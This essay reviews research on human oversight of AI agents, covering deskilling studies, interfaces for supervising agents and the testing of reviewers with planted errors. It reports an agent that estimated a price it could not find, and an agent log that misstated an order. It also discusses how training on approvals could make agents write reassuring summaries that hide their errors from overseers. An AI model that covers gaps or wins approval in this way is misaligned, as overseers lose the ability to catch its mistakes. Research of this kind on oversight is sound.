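*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of learning. The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could consult a chat assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

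Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The gap may be slightly smaller than those 17 percentage points, because Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). People with AI were not significantly faster. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task.

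The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors, and smallest on reading code. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing these errors. The breakdown by question type was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. If it holds up, people who use AI miss out most on learning to debug, which is the skill that reviewers of AI-written code most need.

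Scores also varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
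| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected their learning, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning people to ask such questions.

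The quiz came right after the tasks and covered one library, so it does not show how well people would supervise code after two years of working this way. Participants also received a flat fee and had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because users do even less of the work. This is plausible, but they tested only a chat assistant. They also had no comparison group helped by a colleague, who might have taught people just as little by handing them the answer.

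### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on disuse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

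The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. Such a fall would be serious for patients if it lasted. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, according to Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, and may have paid less attention to each one.

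*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if doctors had lost skill.

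With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, a lower rate than before they had AI. Having fewer adenomas to find, or less time to look for them, would lower detection both with and without AI. Loss of unaided skill explains the lower rate with AI less easily, unless doctors had also stopped looking beyond the spots it marked. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the drop as a reason for further research, not a demonstrated effect.

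Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Romańczyk said the team couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or did the examination differently. They were still using AI on other dates and could have carried over a habit of searching less.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

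| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (while using AI on other dates) |
| Six experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary. They also mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when they had AI, which would be consistent with a change in how they search.

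The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and the practice they gained in that time could have hidden any harm. Practice could also have hidden harm in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection.

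Performance can also fall too quickly for loss of skill to be the reason. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference abstract, analysed 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 per cent of their first three examinations of the day and 39.9 per cent of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 per cent all day. The doctors using AI may have begun to ignore its alerts as the day went on.

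### "My intuition is rusting"

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 cancer-care professionals for a year after their hospital system introduced AI that drafts radiation treatment plans. The study included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 observed working sessions in which people thought aloud. Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But a senior doctor said he less often sensed at once that something was wrong with a complex plan, and described this as "My intuition is rusting". The researchers call this gradual dulling of expert judgement "intuition rust".

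The study's best evidence is a change in one planner's behaviour. She had normally drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand, but after seeing the AI's plan she often stopped at one or two. No errors resulted, and the plans remained acceptable. The change shows that she was using her skill less, which could eventually weaken it, but not that it had already declined.

By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, a couple of participants took longer to make a plan without AI than they used to. The paper describes no timed test from before the AI was introduced, so they may have been judging from memory. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers changed the software during the year to show who had made each decision and why. People often notice a change in themselves before anyone measures it, so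 these accounts deserve attention, but they can't show how large the loss was.

Experienced staff tended to know when to distrust the AI, and one ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes felt secure even in complex cases. They may never have developed this judgement, which the experienced staff feared losing.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

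Mitchell and colleagues combine these worries into the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they argue that people lose skill and awareness when they stop doing the work themselves, so each task an overseer hands over leaves her a little less able to judge the next. Part of their evidence is the intuition rust paper. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

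Developers commonly train models on people's reactions, and a tired or unskilled supervisor approves work that an alert one would reject. If developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next supervisor even less careful, creating a feedback loop.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one version of an agent gets 5 per cent of its tasks wrong but explains its work plainly, so overseers catch 80 per cent of the errors and reject 4 per cent of its work. Another version gets 10 per cent wrong but writes such reassuring summaries that overseers catch only 20 per cent of the errors and reject 2 per cent of its work. A developer who chooses the version with the higher approval rate will pick the second, although overseers miss eight errors per hundred tasks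 with that version and only one with the first.

The evidence for the separate links is uneven.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People learn less from work they hand over | One randomised trial, over about an hour |
| Experts lose skills they stop using | Conflicting results in colonoscopy, self-reports in cancer care |
| Tired or less skilled overseers approve more bad work | Indirect: paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session |
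| Developers treat approval as success | Common in training on human feedback, but unclear for approvals of agents' actions |
| Training on approval makes agents more reassuring | Conjecture for agents, though people do prefer chatbots that flatter them |
| Reassuring output makes overseers less careful over time | Conjecture, though incomplete comments made programmers more confident in a short experiment |

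Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". Even if every link exists, each may be weak, and a developer can break the loop by judging agents on results, such as whether refunds were correct. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the models. But this trend would also make careless human approvals matter less.

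None of the studies above compared people who oversee agents with people who do the same work themselves over a period of months, so the evidence for the claim about overseers is incomplete. Overseers who closely read the code an agent writes and ask why it works may learn a good deal.

### Adaptation, obsolete skills and AI as a teacher

People may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, although critics expect them to. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The first argument is convincing for agents that send payments, but less so for agents whose work waits for review. A better argument is that people need feedback to adapt, and they get none from defects they don't notice.

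Some skills may also not be worth keeping. Robert Wachter, who heads a department of medicine in San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that many technologies have harmlessly made old skills obsolete. He said many doctors would struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs the way eighteenth-century doctors did, without a stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote a commentary on the Polish study, replied that AI is different because it can get worse as the world changes, so people have to keep supervising it.

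Both can be right about different skills. The shop's programmer can safely forget how to write a currency conversion, because the agent does that well and she can look it up. But she needs to remember that the date of the exchange rate matters in order to notice the defect. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction when they left code-writing questions out of their quiz.

People can also learn by using AI. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters used it to acquire new skills, although junior recruiters feared they couldn't do parts of their job without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees detected more adenomas while they had AI. These results don't establish that the trainees became better doctors, and the paper's priority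 question for research is how they later perform without AI.

### Data that could settle it

A decisive study would follow both new and experienced staff for at least two years. Randomly chosen teams would give most of their work to agents, and the rest would do most of it themselves. Every six months, everyone would review work containing planted defects without using AI, and half would be paid for each defect they found. If new staff on the agent teams fell behind new staff on the other teams and payment didn't close the gap, they probably never learned the skill. If experienced staff scored lower than they had before, and a few weeks of practice helped but payment didn't, they had lost the skill through disuse. If payment closed the gap immediately in either group, those staff still had the skill but weren't using it.

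The study would need about 3,400 examinations in each period to detect a fall of three percentage points in adenoma detection, half the Polish fall, and more to allow for differences between doctors. The six experienced Norwegian doctors did just over 1,000 in each period.

It would also be hard to keep the comparison teams away from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. Comparing people who started work before and after AI became common avoids that problem, but any difference between the groups may have other causes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a real difference between cohorts in how people practise, but says its tests don't establish that AI caused it.

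Researchers would need a separate experiment to test the feedback loop. They could train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested experts and the other on approvals from tired or inexperienced reviewers, then give both agents' work to new reviewers who don't know which agent produced it. If the new reviewers miss a larger share of the second agent's errors, its training on careless approvals has made them harder to see.

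## Interfaces meant to keep people engaged

Even a supervisor skilled enough to judge an agent's work can miss an error if nothing on the screen prompts her to look for it. Designers have tried to help her see what the agent has done, where it could be wrong and what it will do next, and to make her think before she accepts the result. Few of these designs have been tested by asking people to find known errors, and most of those tests were small.

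### Seeing what the agent did

Magentic-UI is an open-source research system from Microsoft whose agents browse websites, run code and handle files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). One half of the screen lists the agent's actions under the plan step they belong to, and the other half shows the agent's browser live. When a step ends, its actions collapse into a summary that the user can reopen. A progress bar counts the finished steps, and a red dot marks any task that needs the user. The user can also pause the agent and take over its browser.

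Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use this display. Each participant ran three tasks at once. In one, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Across the three tasks, people and agents together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including 10 of 12 for the aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching.

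Participants found the full record long and repetitive, and several relied on the summaries when they came back to a task. But a summary can leave out important details. "Looked up ticket prices" would describe the aquarium run whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. A summary can also repeat a mistake in the record. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, but the order contained only two.

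This first study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with another display or by doing the tasks themselves. Mozannar and colleagues appear to report the same 12 sessions, so the two papers aren't separate evidence on this point.

### Three ways to summarise a run

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short written account of the answer, with underlined phrases. The specification was a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests. In all three, clicking an item opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted.

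Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each summary to review three finished answers to web-research questions. Two of the three answers were wrong. Participants could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell. For some questions, the researchers accepted "too little information" as the right response.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
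|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one properly. A flowchart of the shop's refund change would have looked reassuring because it would have shown that the agent found the currency file, edited it and ran the tests.

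The specification did best, but these figures can't establish that it is the better design. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from only about 23 judgements. Each summary also came with its own questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder. The specification took the longest to use, and some people couldn't tell how its items fitted into what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. On average, they liked the full record least of the four displays but thought it would help them most with checking.

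### More confidence but no more errors caught

The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled the record to the supporting text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

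Participants judged 73 per cent of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77 per cent with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful improvement. The counts below, calculated from their reported averages, show that the small gain did not come from finding more errors.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
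| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary record, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. A team could therefore have caught some of the missed errors by sending every low-confidence approval to a second reviewer. With the new display that difference disappeared, so the same policy would have achieved little.

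The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers marked the requirements by hand based on what the agent reported, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In a product, the ticks would have to be generated automatically, which could introduce more mistakes.

These results come from only 12 people, so the 41 seconds they saved on the errors they caught could be due to chance, and the margin of error for the rise in misplaced confidence extends to about zero. The study could also have missed a modest improvement in detection, particularly since some participants used the web to redo the task themselves, which would help equally with either display. But the result fits the common objection that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Similarly, incomplete comments made the programmers who judged AI-written assertions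 more confident.

Participants valued the list of assumptions, and in the second study some used it to find errors. One complained that the checklist gave no degree of confidence and seemed to present every tick as completely certain. Others still worried about what it left out, because they could check the facts in front of them but could not tell whether the agent had missed a better source.

### Shared plans and action gates

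Shared planning lets the user influence what the agent will do, whereas the displays above describe work it has already done. Magentic-UI drafts a plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan, and the agent starts only when she accepts. If it has to change the plan during the run, it asks for her approval again.

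Mozannar and colleagues measured the benefit with simulated users. The agent working alone correctly answered 30.3 per cent of 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent when a second language model played the user and had a human-written plan for each question, although the agent asked the simulated user for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. When the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model than the agent, accuracy was 42.6 per cent.

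These results show that an agent can make good use of help from someone who knows how to do the task, but not whether a real user would notice a bad plan, because the simulated user started with a good one. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, when the agent had none.

Participants in the 12-person study mostly edited plans to add their own preferences, and several were disappointed when the agent ignored a change. *Plan-Then-Execute*, an experiment cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared oversight strategies and found that planning did not make people better at correcting problematic actions.

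A plan also can't list every choice in advance. Nobody planning the aquarium task would have thought to say what the agent should do if it couldn't find a youth price. If the agent stopped to ask about each such choice, the user would spend much of the run answering questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest interrupting the user for important choices and listing the others for later review, though they leave open how to decide which choices are important.

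Magentic-UI's action gates make a similar distinction, with developers labeling each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could be harmless or could place an order, so another language model decides whether to ask the user. Six of the 12 participants thought the system didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more requests than were strictly necessary. Several wanted a third choice besides approving and refusing, so they could tell the agent what to do instead.

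Users can see from a gate like this that an action matters, but not what might be wrong with it. The 12-person study did not measure how often people refused harmful actions, and Anthropic's test with planted commands is a reason not to assume they would refuse them.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick judgements. Doctors and pilots used them before AI researchers did, in forms such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", in which a doctor pauses to reconsider. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). An interface can, for instance, delay the AI's recommendation or ask users to justify their decisions.

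In one study, cognitive forcing designs made people significantly less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that only explained the AI's recommendation. However, people tended to trust and like a design less when it helped them more. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the designs that work, and any it kept might do little for the people least inclined to check the AI's advice.

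Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the method on AI-written plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants, recruited online, reviewed five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews, each with the AI's plan and a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the researchers had planted a fault in the plan, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through one of the four procedures below, then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

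| Condition | People | What they had to do before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Pick at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed, using a list or their own words |
| What if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

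People who saw the assumptions prompt missed the smallest share of the planted faults, and people who saw the what-if prompt missed the largest. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The experiment therefore supports using the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt more strongly than it supports using either over a "Proceed" button.

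Even that is uncertain, because a second analysis in the paper points the opposite way from the main result. After adjusting for the task and participants' traits, it estimates that people judged 33 per cent of cases accurately with the assumptions prompt and 52 per cent with no prompt. It also implies that people did better on the faulty work, whereas the unadjusted figures show that they did worse. This may be because the model treated inaccurate judgements as accurate and accurate ones as inaccurate. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent and do not explain the conflict.

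Participants rated the combination of both prompts as more helpful than either prompt alone, although it did not significantly reduce the share of faults they missed. In the 2021 experiment, too, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who tried each prompt separately. One hadn't known where to start checking until the assumptions prompt sent them back to a step of the plan, which turned out to rely on information that wasn't in the source document. Another found that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

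People may come to answer any such question out of habit. These prompts had no right or wrong answers, so a person in a hurry could pick an option at random. Participants often answered the assumptions prompt for more than one step, though one was enough, which suggests that they took it seriously. But the session lasted only about an hour, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. After a few hundred reviews, a programmer may click through the question as she clicks through permission requests. An experimenter could test this by asking some people the question at every review and others only when a change was risky, and planting faults in their ordinary work in the first week and again in the twelfth. If the second group still caught more faults in week twelve, that would justify leaving some reviews without a question.

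Other prompts make people reason before they see the AI's work. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners worked through a programming problem step by step before the software revealed the AI's code. This kept learners more engaged than the other techniques tested. Fischer and colleagues have proposed a set of Socratic questions for people who make decisions with a machine's help. Neither study shows that experienced reviewers would catch more errors, because the experiment tested learning and the Socratic questions are a proposal.

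### Proposals for showing what nobody has checked

"All tests passed" would mislead people less if the screen also showed what the tests left out. Programmers already have tools that mark lines of code no test has run. Those tools would not have exposed the refund defect, because the tests did run the faulty line, only never with a purchase from an earlier day. A more useful display would list requirements instead of lines:

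| Requirement | Where it comes from | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund in the currency the customer paid in | The programmer's request | Yes, passed |
| Refund each order only once | The shop's terms | Yes, passed |
| Use the exchange rate from the day of purchase | The shop's terms | No test with an earlier purchase |

The yellow question marks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study are the closest tested equivalent, but the study did not examine their effect separately. One participant in the second study liked the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two summaries seemed overconfident to that participant.

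A specific list may work better than a general warning. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had a general warning about the automatic checks, but often didn't check the requirement that the code broke. The list above would show them where to look. Somebody still has to think of each row, though. If the agent built the list only from the programmer's request, the third row would be missing and every remaining row would be marked "passed".

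In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) focus more on whether supervisors stay motivated. In four workshops, they gave people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they learned where the AI was weak and looked for mistakes there, or when they made sure that borderline answers got a fair grade.

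Faas and colleagues derive 12 considerations for designers from these discussions, participants' paper mock-ups and a theory of what makes a good job. They have not tested whether an interface that follows these considerations helps people catch more errors. Checking mainly where the AI has been weak before is more interesting than checking everything, but it could miss new kinds of error.

### The refund change with a better screen

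The best-supported addition to the message the programmer read after her meeting would be a short list of the agent's assumptions, each linked to the code it affects. One item would read "Converts refunds at the rate on the day of the refund." People found errors with such lists in the second study of agent summaries, and the assumptions prompt did best in the main analysis of the planning experiment. The list is worth trying, though neither result shows that it would help her catch more defects than the ordinary record would.

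She might still approve that line, because using the exchange rate on the day of the refund sounds sensible. A question with a definite answer could prevent this. Before showing her the code, the screen could show an example in which a customer paid €90 for a $100 item when a dollar cost €0.90. The dollar has since risen to €0.95. How much should the customer get back? If she answers €90, the screen can show that the agent's code would refund €95, and she would have to explain the difference before accepting the change. If she isn't sure, she has a reason to check the shop's terms.

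This would take her perhaps a minute, which is reasonable for code that pays out money but a nuisance for a font change. Asking the question only for such code should also make a habit form more slowly. A plan that named the exchange rate would have helped sooner. Asking her to approve each of the six edits probably would not have helped, because none of them would have looked dangerous.

The list and the question work only if the agent, or whoever sets up the display, recognises that the date is a choice. An agent that never considered the purchase date won't list it as an assumption or write an example in which the two dates differ. The programmer would then see a list with nothing wrong on it, and she might approve the change more confidently than if she had seen only the bare message.

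## Staffing, testing and automating the checks

A better interface won't help a programmer much if she has forty changes to review by Friday and her bonus depends on how many go live. Mitchell and colleagues list measures that only an employer can take, including breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, reviewers who have the right expertise and gain nothing by approving, and planted errors to test whether reviewers still notice faults. They argue that breaks, rotation and planted errors keep working even as a reviewer's judgement deteriorates, because these measures don't rely on that judgement. The measures are all proposals, and the nearest evidence for most of them comes from other fields, especially airport security.

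### Time, practice and independence

Suppose the programmer has two hours a day for reviews and a proper review takes 15 minutes, so she can do eight. If she receives 20 changes a day, she has six minutes for each. With a limit of eight, her manager has to decide whether the other 12 wait, go to someone else or go live unread. Mitchell and colleagues would also drop targets that reward volume, like the one at the company He and colleagues studied. The evidence for a limit is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but Anthropic didn't test a limit.

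The evidence for breaks comes from airport screening. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2 per cent at first, then faster as the shift went on. This supports taking breaks, but it doesn't show how much a break restores detection, and it may not apply fully to code reviewers, who don't have to keep up with a queue of passengers. Rotation is also harder with agents than with bags, because each bag is a separate case, whereas someone who takes over a half-finished run has to work out the state of the task. Supervisors should therefore change over between runs.

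Regular unaided work also has only a partial precedent. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need recurrent computer-based training to keep their detection rates high. That supports practising detection, which isn't quite the same as working without AI. Since the evidence of skill loss is mixed, unaided work is a precaution. One afternoon a fortnight would take 5 per cent of the programmer's working time. She should spend it on the things she has to judge, for example by working out test cases from the shop's terms.

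The programmer also gains by approving the refund change, because approval finishes her task. A colleague with nothing to gain would have less reason to approve it carelessly, but would know less about its purpose and would need time to study it and the authority to delay a release. A second reader may not help as much as managers expect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people searched images for rare targets. In some experiments, using two searchers reduced the extra misses that rarity causes, but in others it did not.

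### How airports plant errors

Employers can't judge reviewers by how much checking they do. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, nearly everyone ran extra checks, yet most silent defects remained. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, as well as whether an approval step exists. The simplest way to measure detection is to plant errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

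Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon with the image of a real passenger's bag. The test puts no weapon in the bag itself, so nobody has to remove one afterwards. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that showed screeners these fictional weapons at random. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages that follow. A screener who reports the weapon learns that it was a projected image, and one who doesn't report it within a set time learns that she missed one. A screener who raises an alarm when there was no projected image learns that too, so she knows her suspicion concerns the bag itself.

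A screener's score is the share of projected weapons she reports. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), many airports require screeners who score below a minimum to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work. The average score at the European airport in that study was 88 per cent.

Planted errors in code are harder to remove. A copy of a real change with a wrong exchange rate inserted would still run, so somebody could release it. The review software would have to block that copy whatever the reviewer decided, notify her immediately that it was a test, and then give her the original.

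### What planted errors do to attention

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when 50 per cent did. Becker and colleagues tested whether planting extra targets, which makes targets less rare, would help. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one ordinary screen in ten contained a T. Scattering 50 planted Ts among 250 ordinary screens, with feedback after each planted one, helped students find more of the ordinary Ts without noticeably more false alarms.

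Planting targets mainly helped people find the kind planted most often. In another of their experiments, 81 students looked for both T and O, and four-fifths of the planted targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be due to chance. Eye tracking in a separate experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but did not inspect more shapes overall, which may explain the difference. If a company plants only wrong exchange rates, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting those but not at spotting a missing security check.

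A team would also have to plant many errors. The 50 planted Ts raised the share of screens with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. If 2 per cent of a team's changes are faulty, reaching 25 per cent would take about 31 planted errors for every 100 real changes, or nearly a third more reviewing. The team could still use a few planted errors to measure detection, but they might do little to improve it. Evidence from real airports is more encouraging. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted image projection compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging, though those airports may have differed in other ways.

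### What a score can tell an employer

Suppose a reviewer truly catches 60 per cent of errors like the planted ones. Her score will vary by luck, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is her true detection rate and *n* is the number of planted errors. The last column of the table shows how often she would fail if the employer required a score of at least 50 per cent, even though her true detection rate meets that standard.

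| Planted errors | Time needed at one a week | Margin of error | Chance of scoring below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 months | 21 points | 13% |
| 50 | 1 year | 14 points | 6% |
| 100 | 2 years | 10 points | 2% |

With 20 planted errors, she could plausibly catch anywhere from eight to 16. An employer who tested her with 20 every month would have about an 80 per cent chance of failing her at least once a year. But 100 errors take so long to collect that her skill, or the agent, may have changed by the end. A team can get an answer sooner by pooling results. If ten reviewers each see ten different planted errors, the team's catch rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and nobody needs to look at individual scores.

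The margin of error doesn't account for planted errors being easier or harder to spot than real ones. In the airport study, 51 professional screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, and 34 per cent seemed to have an unrealistic position or scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. A software company could plant real errors that were missed at first and found later, though these would still leave out the errors nobody ever found.

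### Gaming and surveillance

A screener who learns what fake images look like may start looking for fakes instead of weapons. Screeners may also find out about tests in advance. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests checkpoints by sending people through with prohibited items. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how screeners at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor repeated these tests than they had with local testers. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

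Outsiders aren't always stricter. When TSA staff replaced a contractor as examiners for the annual certification, pass rates fell, and officials said this was because the staff marked less flexibly. Results can also go missing. Nearly 14 per cent of airports reported no image-projection data for 2013, and TSA said incompatible software had kept the feature switched off on some machines for long periods.

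Mitchell and colleagues warn that testing overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. This is a particular problem for the signals they propose tracking besides planted errors, such as whether reviews get shorter or reviewers disagree less often. A reviewer can leave a change open without reading it, or object to one at random. Results on planted errors are harder to fake, and people have less reason to try if a poor score leads to a break or retraining, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, rather than a smaller bonus.

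### Should software do the routine checks?

All these measures depend on people continuing to check a large share of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes that people make decisions at set points chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, review other work in batches and get help from AI. Agents that prove reliable would need fewer approvals, but an agent whose defects give no obvious sign can also appear reliable.

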